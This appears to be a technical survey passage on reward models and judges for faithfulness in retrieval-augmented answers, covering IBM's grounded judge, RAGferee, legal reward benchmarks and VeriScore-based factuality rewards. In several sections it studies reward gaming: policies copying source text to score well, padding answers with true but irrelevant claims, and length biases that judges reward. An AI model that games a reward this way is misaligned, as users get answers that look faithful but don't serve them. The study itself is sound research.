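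Low scores from other learned judges take the place of human labels here. The passage supports the reply "Two hours earlier than on Saturdays" to the question about Sunday closing, but only after a subtraction. A metric that misses the subtraction would teach the new judge that a correct answer is a hallucination. If the metrics instead accept an invented detail, that response is never used as the losing response, and the new judge isn't trained to reject it. FactCC was a weak choice for conversational text. *WeCheck* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that it scored 61 on dialogue, on a scale where guessing gives 50, while SummaC scored 81.

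Naseem and colleagues report no human check of any of the four recipes. Their work uses no human preference labels, as intended, but it still depends on human labour, because people wrote and labelled the entailment data that makes up most of the training set.

### A small judge and its benchmark

The preference model starts from DeBERTa-v3-large, a modest encoder with 435 million parameters. An encoder reads a whole text at once and can relate each word to the words on both sides of it. An extra signal on every token marks whether it belongs to the response or to the document and conversation. Naseem and colleagues had 1.8 million entailment pairs and 0.7 million synthetic pairs. They trained the model for 100,000 steps of 20 examples each, or about two million examples in total.

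Naseem and colleagues trained five versions: one on entailment pairs alone, three with one synthetic recipe added, and one on all the data. Entailment pairs outnumbered each type of synthetic pair by ten to one, so in a version with one recipe added, roughly 180,000 of the two million training examples, about 9%, were synthetic. Any difference between such a version and the entailment-only one comes from this small share or from chance, since they trained each version only once and did not search for better training settings.

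To test whether the judge could recognise unfaithful text, they used the benchmark introduced in *TRUE*. It gathers eleven datasets in which people had judged summaries, dialogue replies, paraphrases and factual claims against a source text, and converts their judgements to a single yes or no. The measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen consistent text a higher score than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. A judge that guesses gets 50 out of 100, and a perfect one gets 100.

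| Judge | Dialogue | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI classifier, 11 billion parameters | 77.7 | 81.5 |
| WeCheck | 86.2 | 84.8 |
| Entailment pairs only | 86.4 | 83.1 |
| + swapped questions | 86.4 | 83.3 |
| + model-gap | 86.7 | 80.7 |
| + filtered samples | 86.2 | 83.6 |
| + all three | 87.2 | 84.3 |

The version trained on all the data beat WeCheck by one point on dialogue but scored half a point lower overall. The comparison is useful because both start from the same DeBERTa model. Wu and colleagues first trained WeCheck on entailment data, then had three automatic checkers score real language-model output. A statistical model used the checkers' agreements to estimate how reliable each one was, and their combined verdicts became WeCheck's labels. They also trained WeCheck directly on PAWS, the benchmark's paraphrase dataset, which may account for some of its overall lead.

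The grounded preference model raises a similar worry, since FEVER and VitaminC are in both its training data and the benchmark. The overlap may not have affected the scores. Wu and colleagues left fact-checking out of their tests, and their overall figures for WeCheck and ANLI match those that Naseem and colleagues report. If the new judge's overall scores cover the same datasets, they exclude FEVER and VitaminC, but Naseem and colleagues do not specify which datasets they cover.

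Naseem and colleagues' claim to the best dialogue result also depends on a comparison with few competitors. *A synthetic data approach for domain generalization of NLI models*, a preprint from February 2024, had already claimed a new best result on the benchmark as a whole, but they do not include its model. The small size of their judge is a better reason to be impressed. With 435 million parameters, it outscored an 11-billion-parameter ANLI classifier, which Roit and colleagues had used as a reward. The choice of network also mattered. With the full data, a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 reached only 68.6 overall, and a 770-million-parameter T5 reached 77.4. Naseem and colleagues suspect that DeBERTa did better because it reads in both directions, but they note that the three networks also differed in their earlier training.

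Adding the model-gap pairs slightly raised the dialogue score but lowered the overall score by 2.4 points, so the datasets outside dialogue lost between three and four points on average. Naseem and colleagues suggest that the pairs contribute more to general preference than to faithfulness. This fits the method used to build the pairs, which doesn't include checking answers against the document.

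It is unclear how much any of these scores shows about a judge's value in training. AUC is calculated without choosing a cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable text, and *Schroedinger's Threshold* (2024) argues, using data from the same benchmark, that a good AUC does not guarantee good accuracy once a cut-off must be chosen. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a cut-off either, but the judge must rank different answers to the same prompt. The AUC pools texts about different documents, so a judge could score well on easy comparisons between documents and still confuse two plausible answers to one question.

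### Mistral under the new judges

The policy was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, an open model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters. The results that follow are therefore dated, and other groups have since built preference models for retrieved documents. Naseem and colleagues trained Mistral with PPO on about 100,000 prompts from eight datasets. The largest group, 22,216 prompts, came from ELI5, a set of questions that need long explanations. The KL coefficient started at 0.05, and replies were limited to 150 tokens. To save memory, the team compressed Mistral's parameters to four bits each and trained only small matrices added to them. A run took 38 hours on one graphics processor.

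GPT-4 then compared the trained policies in pairs. For each comparison, Naseem and colleagues drew 300 items, 50 from each of six datasets, three of which had supplied training prompts. They gave GPT-4 the document, the conversation and the two replies in shuffled order, and instructed it to choose a winner or declare a tie by considering correctness and helpfulness together and ignoring length.

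GPT-4 preferred Mistral trained against the entailment-only judge to the original Mistral. That trained policy then served as the baseline for the versions with synthetic data. All of them beat it, and the model-gap version did so by the widest margin, winning 62% of comparisons and losing 23%. On 300 items this is about 186 wins to 69 losses, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Combining every kind of synthetic data brought a smaller gain than model-gap data alone, although the combined judge scored best on the faithfulness benchmark.

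Naseem and colleagues also compared their best version with two outside judges, OA-RM and WeCheck, used as rewards in the same way. All three judges start from DeBERTa-v3-large, so they differ mainly in training data and objective. The policy trained with the model-gap judge won by margins of 7 to 9 points. With 300 items, and ties as common as in the 62-to-23 comparison, such a margin has a sampling error of about 10 points in either direction, so the result is consistent with a modest advantage or with none. The river and sperm whale replies illustrate the faults the new judge was meant to correct, but two chosen examples do not make up for the small sample.

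Even a tie would be interesting, because OA-RM was trained on human preferences for helpful answers and the model-gap judge was not. If the two are equally good rewards, a developer with documents and a few open models could do without a preference dataset, at least for this task and as judged by GPT-4.

### Where GPT-4 and the metrics part ways

In an appendix, Naseem and colleagues score the trained policies with ANLI, FactCC and SummaC, this time on the development sets of the six evaluation datasets. They also measure how closely the wording of each reply matches the document. They report the results without discussing them.

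| Judge used to train Mistral | ANLI | FactCC | SummaC | Match with document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Mistral) | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Entailment pairs only | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| + swapped questions | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| + filtered samples | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| + model-gap | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

GPT-4 preferred the model-gap policy to the entailment-only policy by 62% to 23%, but the entailment-only policy scored higher on all three metrics, including 0.81 against 0.45 on SummaC. The project aimed to make answers stick more closely to documents. On ANLI, one measure of this, the model-gap policy scored worst despite being GPT-4's favorite, falling below even the original Mistral, which had received no training for faithfulness.

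One explanation is that GPT-4 rewards less faithful answers. It gave a single verdict on correctness and helpfulness, so a fluent, complete reply with one unsupported detail could beat a drier reply that stayed within the document. The model-gap recipe would encourage such replies because it trains the judge to favour whatever a stronger model writes, and the judge's lower score on the faithfulness benchmark is consistent with this. GPT-4 may simply have the same bias toward a stronger model's prose. However, GPT-4 had the document and instructions to compare the replies with it. In the Microsoft experiment, it was also better than the human annotators at choosing a genuine answer over one with corrupted facts, so it does not generally overlook false statements.

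The other explanation is that the metrics reward copying. A sentence copied from a document follows from that document, whether or not it answers the question. The entailment-only judge's training data contained no questions, so nothing in it would teach the judge to penalize an irrelevant quotation. The last column of the table suggests that the policy learned to copy, since its match with the document rose from 0.10 to 0.75. Adding any one of the synthetic recipes brought the match back down to 0.27 or less. If the entailment-only policy was mostly copying the passage, its high scores are weak evidence of how well it answered, and GPT-4 was right to prefer the alternative.

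Copying cannot fully explain the ANLI scores, because the original Mistral matched the document less closely than the model-gap policy did but scored higher. The model-gap policy may have invented more. It may also have abstained more often, and an entailment classifier can fail to recognise a correct abstention. The difference is only 0.04, from a single training run, and might not appear in a second. GPT-4 preferred the entailment-only policy to the original Mistral, which would be odd if that policy's replies had been irrelevant quotations, so perhaps it usually copied the right sentence.

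Both explanations could be partly true. The entailment-only policy may have copied too much while the model-gap policy strayed further from the source, and a scalar comparison between them would hide both changes. More automatic scores of the same kind would not show how far each explanation holds, because the metrics are themselves learned judges, and three of the four recipes rely on labels or models whose errors could also affect the evaluation. The connection is direct for the filtered samples, where the same three metrics were used to select the training data and evaluate the policy, although even that policy gained little on them.

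Naseem and colleagues ran no human evaluation, though one could have answered the question at moderate cost. Raters would have read the two policies' replies to each of the 300 items and marked separately whether the document supported the reply and whether the reply answered the user. GopherCite's raters had made almost the same two judgements in 2022, and Roit and colleagues had shown with only 100 articles how far an entailment metric could differ from human judgements. Naseem and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 is an imperfect substitute for people and that tests on more policies would strengthen their results.

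Other researchers would have trouble using the original judge to fill this gap. The paper announces the judge's release under an open licence, but IBM's *grounded-preference-model* (2024) page records one upload, on 4 June 2024. More than a year later, the repository still held only a configuration file and a 31-byte description, with no model weights. To find out which of the two policies was more faithful, researchers would have to rebuild the data, retrain the judges and run PPO again before raters could begin.

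## Preference models that judge the use of retrieved documents

Suppose a user asks what "mTOR" stands for, and the retriever returns an abstract about the hormone ghrelin that never mentions the term. One response says that the abstract doesn't define mTOR. Another says the same, then adds that mTOR stands for "mechanistic Target of Rapamycin". That is correct, but it comes from the model's training, and a system meant to answer only from its documents should give the first response. Gemma-2-Skywork, a preference model with 27 billion parameters trained on 80,000 general preference pairs, scored the second response higher.

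In *RAGferee* (2025), Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues measured how often general preference models favour abstaining when the retrieved passages are insufficient. Llama-3.1-Skywork, with 8 billion parameters, scored the correct abstention above an attempted answer in only 8.0% of these comparisons. Random scoring would give 50%, so the model consistently favoured an attempt to answer. When the passages did contain the answer, it scored the attempt above a needless refusal 92.8% of the time. Coman and colleagues attribute this preference in general judges to training data that lacks justified abstentions, which is plausible because people who rate a general assistant usually want an answer.

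### Four criteria and two levels of chance

Both percentages come from ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 response pairs that Salesforce released to test judges on answers based on supplied text. Two of its eight parts test whether a judge prefers an answer when the text contains one and a refusal when it doesn't. The other six test faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, each in question answering and in summarisation. The criteria are ranked, so completeness matters only between responses that are equally faithful. In one conciseness pair, the question is who played Stormy in the film *Odd Thomas*. Both responses name Addison Timlin, but the worse one also lists two other actors and then repeats the answer.

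A scalar judge scores each response separately and earns a point if it scores the better response higher, so random guessing gets 50% on average. A generative judge reads both responses together and may favour whichever comes first, so the benchmark presents each pair in both orders and awards the point only if the judge picks the better response both times. Random guessing then gets 25% on average, and a judge that always picks the first response gets 0%.

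This makes the two kinds of judge hard to compare. OpenAI's o1, used as a generative judge, scored 55.3%, about 30 points above chance, while the scalar Gemma-2-Skywork scored 59.7%, about 10 points above chance. o1's average accuracy over the two orders could be anywhere from about 55%, if it was wrong in both orders on every pair it failed, to about 78%, if it was right in exactly one order on each of them. The overall score doesn't show where in that range the average falls.

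The benchmark's gold labels, the verdicts it treats as correct, are also open to question. In one completeness pair, the question is which war was taking place in *Wonder Woman*, and the supplied text sets the film in the First World War. The response labelled better discusses the comic book's move to the Second World War and never mentions the film's war. The response labelled worse names the film's war but places the comic book "in the 1970s, during World War II". Even the approved abstention about mTOR reveals the answer, because it mentions the "mechanistic target of rapamycin" while explaining what the abstract lacks.

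### Harder retrieval, labelled by four models

An earlier benchmark tests different faults. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *RAG-RewardBench*, collected 1,485 response pairs using questions from 18 datasets, six retrievers and 24 language models. Some pairs test general helpfulness and harmlessness, and the rest fall into four scenarios:

| Scenario | What the better response does |
|---|---|
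| Multi-hop reasoning | Combines evidence from several documents without a break in the logic |
| Fine-grained citation | Cites precisely, with no missing or superfluous references |
| Appropriate abstention | Declines, or asks for more information, when the documents are insufficient |
| Conflict robustness | Follows the true documents when others contain falsehoods |

For the last scenario, GPT-4o wrote false documents to mix with the real ones. A judge therefore has to favour the true answer over a false one that a supplied document supports. FaithEval had done the opposite, giving models credit for following a false document, such as one stating that wood is magnetic.

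Four commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) provided the labels by rating every response on a five-point scale for qualities such as correctness and faithfulness. Jin and colleagues dropped prompts on which the four disagreed too much, averaged the remaining ratings, and kept pairs whose averages differed by one to two points. A graduate-level annotator also labeled 300 pairs, and these labels correlated with the models' at 0.84.

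They then tested 45 judges, including the four labelling models. The best, a 70-billion-parameter generative judge called Skywork-Critic, chose the response labelled better 78.3% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Accuracy on citations was about 10 points lower on average than on general helpfulness. The labelling models did worse than one might expect, with GPT-4o matching the labels 69.2% of the time, Gemini 64.4%, Claude 60.5% and GPT-4o-mini 59.5%. As labellers they had detailed guidelines for each quality, and the average of four ratings can differ from any one of them. Still, a model that matches only 60% of the labels it helped to produce gives unstable verdicts on close pairs, and a low score on this benchmark may partly reflect noise in the labels.

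Jin and colleagues also tested whether benchmark scores predict how well a preference model chooses among answers. For questions that require several documents, seven models each chose the answer they rated best out of 32. Models that scored higher on the multi-hop pairs tended to choose better answers, with an average correlation of 0.80. This estimate is imprecise because it comes from seven models, and the test covered only one of the four scenarios.

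### How RAGferee builds 4,000 pairs

Coman and colleagues wanted training pairs in which the preferred response depends on the documents. They started with about 800,000 questions from MS MARCO, a dataset that supplies ten short web passages per question and marks the passages that contribute to the answer. They discarded the 38% of questions with no contributing passage as too easy and made harder cases from the rest. They looked up each passage's web page in a separate collection of about ten million documents. If the page for any contributing passage was missing, they relabelled the question as unanswerable. The judge then receives passages on the right subject that lack key evidence. Some of these labels may be wrong, because another passage may still contain the whole answer.

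DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, corrected the grammar of each question and tagged it by topic, difficulty, popularity and how quickly its answer goes out of date. It also flagged questions that were unclear, harmful or not really requests for facts, which the researchers removed. They used the tags to draw a varied sample of 50,000 questions, 5,000 of them unanswerable. They sampled again after the pairs were made, and the two rounds cut the share of simple questions from 66% of the original pool to 25% of the final set.

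Fifteen openly licensed models then answered the questions from the retrieved passages. DeepSeek-V3 read each answer and recorded whether it addressed the question and whether the passages supported it. For unanswerable questions, it recorded whether the answer admitted that the evidence was missing. Fixed rules turned these labels into pairs:

- If the question has an answer, the winner must address it and have the passages' support. The loser either fails to address the question or addresses it without support.
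- If the question has no answer in the passages, the winner says so and the loser tries to answer anyway.

The first rule covers questions, which were missing from the entailment pairs used to train IBM's judge. The sampling also avoids the weakness of IBM's model-gap pairs, from which a judge could learn to recognise the stronger model's style. Each time a model supplied a winner or a loser, the procedure lowered its chance of supplying another of the same kind. Each of the fifteen models ended up writing 6% to 7% of the winners and 6% to 9% of the losers, so a response's author reveals little about its label.

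The resulting dataset has 5,000 pairs, with 4,000 used for training and the rest for development and testing. About 400 of the training pairs concern abstention. Coman and colleagues used the training pairs to fine-tune four language models of 7 to 24 billion parameters as scalar judges, with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Fine-tuning each model took three to eight GPU-hours.

| Scalar judge | Answerable | Unanswerable | Faithful | Complete | Concise | All eight parts |
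|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Skywork, 8B | 92.8 | 8.0 | 72.8 | 64.4 | 52.5 | 59.4 |
| Gemma-2-Skywork, 27B | 88.8 | 23.2 | 76.8 | 64.4 | 43.5 | 59.7 |
| RAGferee, 24B | 92.4 | 81.6 | 87.2 | 65.6 | 76.5 | 75.2 |
| RAGferee, 24B, trained without documents | 76.0 | 11.2 | 72.8 | 60.4 | 59.6 | 56.9 |

The middle columns give the question-answering parts of ContextualJudgeBench, and chance is 50 throughout. The largest RAGferee judge scored 75.2% overall, compared with 59.7% for the best earlier scalar judge. Most of the gain came from abstention and conciseness. Completeness barely improved, as expected, since neither rule rewards it. With only 1,000 pairs, the average RAGferee judge already beat every earlier model in the comparison.

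The last row shows that the documents matter. When Coman and colleagues trained the same four models without the retrieved passages, overall scores fell to between 52% and 57%, about the level of the general preference models. They also had to leave out the label for factual support, because it refers to the passages, and the resulting change in the pairs may explain some of the drop. On unanswerable questions, the four judges scored between 7% and 25%. Even when trained on pairs in which the abstention wins, a judge cannot learn when abstaining is right without seeing the passages.

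One model's labels determine the entire training set, and Coman and colleagues did not compare them with human judgements. An example from their data shows why that matters. The question is how Oprah Winfrey built schools, and the three retrieved passages describe the graduates of her academy in South Africa. The winning answer copies the three passages, including their reference numbers. The losing answer explains that she founded the academy in 2007 and adds details that the passages don't contain. The copy is faithful to the passages but doesn't tell the user how she built anything, so by the first rule it should not have won.

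### When the documents mislead the judge

The ranking reversed on RAG-RewardBench, where the four RAGferee judges scored between 59% and 63% and Gemma-2-Skywork scored 74.1%. When Coman and colleagues removed the documents from the test, the RAGferee judges' scores rose to between 63% and 69%. They conclude that the benchmark, whose labels come from models, mostly measures general preferences and often supplies irrelevant documents.

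The detailed results support this only in part. For the 14-billion-parameter judge, the documents raised accuracy on multi-hop reasoning from 57.8% to 70.6%, but lowered it from 72.3% to 43.5% on conflicting documents and from 92.3% to 51.0% on general harmlessness. The other three judges showed the same pattern. The documents therefore helped where the answer had to be assembled from them, and reduced accuracy most where they contained falsehoods or material that the response should not repeat.

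One of the conflict questions is who directed *Man of the House*. One retrieved passage correctly names Stephen Herek as the director of the 2005 film, and four planted ones name Quentin Tarantino. The 14-billion-parameter judge preferred an answer that settled on Tarantino when it was given the passages, and the answer that settled on Herek when it was not. That answer was not fully grounded either, since it credited a 1995 film of the same name to a director whom none of the passages mention.

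The RAGferee judge mostly rewarded answers that the passages support, as it was trained to do. This criterion doesn't determine how to judge answers when passages disagree, or when the supported answer would reveal someone's private data. A developer whose retriever searches the open web would also need preference pairs for those cases.

### Legal questions with the evidence removed

An unsupported legal answer can sound convincing and do serious harm. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, adapted the RAGferee approach to law. They began with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a reference answer and a supporting passage from a collection of 4,876 passages.

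For each question, the researchers built six sets of ten passages. Three sets contained the supporting passage and nine distractors. The other three contained ten distractors and excluded everything from the section of the source where the supporting passage appeared. Within each group of three, one set used random distractors, one used passages that BM25 ranked highly for shared words, and one used passages that a neural retriever scored as similar in meaning. When the supporting passage was missing, the four language models that wrote the answers correctly abstained 95% of the time with random distractors, but only 74% of the time with distractors chosen by BM25 or the neural retriever.

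GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, labelled all 2,400 answers. It recorded whether each one attempted the question and, if so, whether it was faithful to the passages, correct according to the reference answer, and complete. A rule then compared each pair of answers to the same question and passages. If the supporting passage was present, an attempt beat an abstention, and two attempts were compared on faithfulness, then on correctness if they tied, and then on completeness if they tied again. If the supporting passage was absent, an abstention beat any attempt, and nothing else counted. Of the 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 produced a winner, and these pairs make up LegalRewardBench.

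In half of them, 610 pairs, an attempt beat an abstention because the evidence was available. The rule settles these comparisons before faithfulness is considered, so an attempt that contradicts the passage still beats an abstention. About a fifth of the attempts fell short on faithfulness, correctness or completeness, so some of the winners were probably bad legal answers, and a lawyer might well prefer the abstention to them.

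Franzone and colleagues had three more models relabel all the answers, and 91.7% of the 1,220 pairs kept the same winner. Most of that agreement comes from the 957 pairs that depend only on whether an answer attempts the question, which is easy to see. Of those, 99.8% kept their winner, so only about 62% of the 263 pairs decided by faithfulness, correctness or completeness did. Most of the other pairs in this group became ties, since just 15 pairs in the whole set reversed.

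Faithfulness caused the most disagreement. Any two of the four models gave the same label 84.3% of the time, but most answers were faithful, so labels assigned at random in the same proportions would have agreed 74.7% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.843 - 0.747}{1 - 0.747} \approx 0.38.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none beyond chance. For correctness, kappa was 0.77. The four models agreed least about the property that a grounded judge is supposed to measure. Even where they agreed, they could all have made the same mistake, and no legal expert checked the labels.

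### Why a short refusal can win by arithmetic

Franzone and colleagues did not add a scoring layer to their judges. They trained language models with DPO and used the probability that the trained model assigns to an answer as its score. The logarithm of that probability is a sum over the answer's tokens:

$$S_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad S_{\text{avg}} = \frac{S_{\text{sum}}}{T}.$$

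Here $T$ is the number of tokens, and $x$ includes the question and the passages. Every logarithm is negative or zero, so each extra token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged.

In the legal pairs, abstentions average about 11 tokens and attempted answers about 100. This difference matters when a judge scores responses by summing their token log-probabilities. For example, a 12-token abstention with an average log-probability of −0.8 has a sum of −9.6, while a 100-token answer with an average of −0.3 has a sum of −30. The abstention scores higher even though the answer's tokens are more predictable on average. To match the abstention's score, the answer would need an average log-probability of −0.096, or a probability of about 91% per token. Such a judge will therefore tend to favour abstention whether or not the passages contain the answer. It will score very well on unanswerable questions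 and very badly on answerable ones, without comparing the responses with the documents.

Averaging removes the automatic penalty on length, and the answer then wins with −0.3 against −0.8. But predictable padding raises the average. If an answer has 20 tokens averaging −0.6 and someone appends 20 tokens of boilerplate averaging −0.1, the sum falls from −12 to −14 but the average rises to −0.35. DPO's formula for the implied score subtracts the starting model's log-probability, which would cancel much of the length effect, but the judges here used only the trained model's probabilities.

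Results on ContextualJudgeBench suggest that this bias is real. Franzone and colleagues used the sum there, and their baseline models scored 79% to 92% on conciseness in question answering but only 24% to 40% on completeness, as one would expect from judges biased toward short answers. The general scalar judges in the RAGferee experiments showed the opposite bias. InternLM-2, trained on 2.4 million general pairs, scored 16% on conciseness with 7 billion parameters and 29% with 20 billion. The direction of length bias depends on how the judge computes its score and on its training data, so a developer can't assume that it always favours long answers.

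To reduce the bias, Franzone and colleagues had a language model, Ministral-8B, rewrite the short responses. It expanded brief but correct abstentions into polite refusals of two or three sentences. Where a brief abstention had lost to a good answer, the model replaced it with a confident answer written without the passages. The researchers then tested judges on 280 legal pairs kept out of training and rewritten in the same way.

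| Pairs used to train the judge | Gemma 2, 2B | Ministral, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8 | 59.3 |
| ContextualJudgeBench | 66.4 | 67.6 |
| Legal | 63.6 | 61.9 |
| Both | 65.7 | 66.0 |
| Legal, rewritten | 81.1 | 81.8 |
| Both, with legal rewritten | 81.4 | 84.9 |

The best judge improved by 25.6 points, and Franzone and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the balanced lengths. The comparison can't establish this, because the test pairs had been rewritten in the same way, which favoured judges trained on rewritten pairs over those trained on the originals. Ministral also wrote the replacement losers in both sets from the same prompt, so a judge could have improved by recognising Ministral's style. The rewriting also changed the task in many pairs from judging whether to answer or abstain to judging which of two answers came from the passages, a useful but different skill.

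The test set is even smaller, with 156 pairs. The Ministral judge's score on these pairs rose from 56.4% to 91.7%. But 138 of them began as choices between answering and abstaining, leaving 12 for faithfulness, four for correctness and two for completeness. Franzone and colleagues split the data by question and kept a tenth for the test, so all 156 pairs come from about ten questions. A judge tends to get pairs that share a question right or wrong together, so the uncertainty in the score is larger than it would be with 156 independent pairs.

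The input limits raise a further doubt. Training cut each example at 1,024 tokens by default, while the legal tests allowed 8,192. Ten legal passages could easily exceed the lower limit, so the judge may have been trained on pairs with some of the evidence missing. The ContextualJudgeBench test also left out 27 of its 400 pairs because they exceeded 4,096 tokens. Coman and colleagues had trained with inputs of up to 32,768 tokens. The experiments here did not test how well either kind of judge handles a long contract or a full case file.

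Transfer to American law is more persuasive evidence, because these questions had no part in the rewriting. On 500 yes-or-no questions about state housing law, each with the relevant statute, the Ministral judge improved from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before training, it almost always answered yes, getting every "yes" question right but only 0.3% of the "no" questions. Afterwards, it got 60.7% of the "yes" questions and 74.2% of the "no" questions right. Given the mix of questions, those figures imply about 67% overall rather than 70.4%, but the improvement is large either way. On 117 bar exam questions, it gained 4.3 points, well within the margin of error. Two larger Qwen models gained less than three points on either test, so the transfer may depend on something particular to Ministral, such as its low initial accuracy.

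### Judges without a policy

None of these projects trained a policy against its judge. Jin and colleagues came closest with their best-of-32 selection. Coman and colleagues kept their judges small enough to use in training but left the experiment for later. Franzone and colleagues' judge is a language model that can write answers, so they could have run a simple version with little extra work by testing whether DPO had improved those answers, but they did not.

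The experiments show that a few thousand pairs can teach a judge to assess the use of retrieved passages, and to recognise when the passages lack the answer, far better than general preference data does. A policy trained on the judge's scores would also be exposed to the flaws in the judge's training labels. If verbatim copies like the Oprah Winfrey answer are common among the winners, the policy could learn to copy its sources. Under the legal rule, it could learn to guess whenever a relevant passage appears, because the rule never ranks an abstention first in that situation, even against a wrong answer.

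## Judges that look up their own evidence

A judge given only the museum's year-old leaflet can't detect that the Saturday closing time has changed. A judge that can search the web might find the current page, which gives five o'clock. Searching lets a judge test factual accuracy as well as faithfulness, provided the pages it finds are right. Search also lets developers train a policy that answers from memory, with no document in its prompt.

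A search has several stages, and a mistake at any of them can make the verdict wrong. To check the answer "Visitors love the museum. It closes at five on Saturdays," the judge first has to extract the claims worth checking and replace "It" with the museum's name so that the closing time can be looked up. It then needs a search query, and leaving out Saturday may bring up the weekday hours. The results may include a travel site that still lists last year's hours. Finally, a language model has to read the results, often just the few lines that the search engine displays for each page, and it may miss a note that the hours apply only in winter. The policy in training receives only a single number, which doesn't show whether a low score came from a bad query or a false claim.

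### Checking one claim at a time

Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, in 2024 to check long answers. A language model splits the answer into short statements, rewrites each one to make sense on its own, drops those that are irrelevant to the question, and searches Google for evidence on the rest. The original version used GPT-3.5-turbo, according to *HalluLens*.

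Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, mainly criticized how SAFE splits text into claims. SAFE extracts everything, including statements that nobody could check or would want to, such as "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "3.2 is a number". It also produced four overlapping claims about Longwood House, starting with "Longwood House is a place", so one fact could count four times in the score. Their method, VeriScore, extracts only claims that describe an event or a state in the world, with the details of time and place needed to check them. The extractor is given up to three sentences before the current one and one after, so it can replace pronouns with names. Raters compared the two methods' lists of claims 360 times and chose SAFE's list 26 times.

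VeriScore then uses each claim, word for word, as a Google query. It collects the titles, links and short extracts of up to ten results, without opening the pages, and a language model decides whether they support the claim. If $S$ of the answer's $C$ claims have support, the score combines precision $P$ with recall $R$:

$$P = \frac{S}{C}, \qquad R = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

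$K$ is the number of supported claims that counts as a complete answer, and VeriScore sets it to the median number of claims that the tested models make on that kind of task. Suppose $K$ is 20. An answer with ten claims, nine of them supported, scores 0.6. An answer with 30 claims, 20 of them supported, scores 0.8, even though it has ten unsupported claims and the shorter answer has only one. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of $K$. On SAFE's version of this measure, GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with $K$ at 64 and 66.4 with $K$ at 178.

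Song and colleagues also had three people judge 320 claims against the search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported". The search results contradicted only nine of the 144 unsupported claims in this sample.

Many of the other 135 may be true. One model wrote that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, but no search result mentioned stuffed animals and the era together. Another wrote that a 1968 championship victory solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. Pages can confirm the victory and the reputation without showing that one strengthened the other. Claims about causes and significance often have this problem, so training a policy on VeriScore creates an incentive to avoid them. VeriScore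 is still used for evaluation, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5.

### From measure to reward

Checking a single answer with the original VeriScore software takes about two minutes, which is far too slow for a training run. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut this to under five seconds by checking all the claims in an answer at once, with copies of Llama-3.3-70B on 32 H100 processors. The model they trained, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was older and much smaller than the one checking claims. It wrote out its reasoning and then answered from memory.

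The judge could therefore consult evidence that the policy never saw. A reward of this kind can hardly teach the policy new facts, because all the policy gets back is a number. It can teach the policy which of its statements to leave out. The Meta team computed the reward as

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[y \succ y_{\mathrm{ref}}],$$

where $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the number of all claims. The last term is worth $\mu$ if a language model prefers the answer to one from the starting model. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. With 15 of 20 claims supported, the first term is 15/21, or about 0.71. A single correct claim earns only 0.5, so the extra 1 in the denominator discourages very short answers.

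The team trained the policy with different weights on the three terms. The figures are averages over six benchmarks, and the last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained policy's answer to the starting model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
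| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and preference | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The policy with the highest precision produced the answers GPT-4o preferred least. It had learned to add general statements that were true but irrelevant. In an early experiment, the team asked a policy who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Better searching or more careful reading wouldn't have caught this, because the claims were correct. The reward needed a relevance term, and adding one raised the win rate above 50%. The reward for the team's main model uses precision and preference and drops the detail term.

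DPO trained on pairs of answers that VeriScore had labelled beforehand reached almost the same precision (67.8%) but a win rate of only 37.8%. The team attributes the difference partly to DPO not training on the policy's current answers. But the DPO pairs were also chosen for precision and similar length, with no check on relevance, so the comparison changes two things at once.

For the final evaluation, the team used the original VeriScore, with other models extracting and verifying the claims. This guards against a policy that has learned to exploit one model's quirks, but the policy could still have learned to exploit quirks of the method itself. The team did no human validation because of the cost, which they put at $4 per answer. At that price, checking 100 answers from each of two policies would have cost $800, which seems little for a project whose training run used 72 H100 processors.

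### One verdict for the whole answer

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* was published in October 2025 by a different Chen and colleagues at the University of Washington. It uses a binary retrieval-augmented reward, which gives each answer a single 1 or 0 instead of scoring its claims separately.

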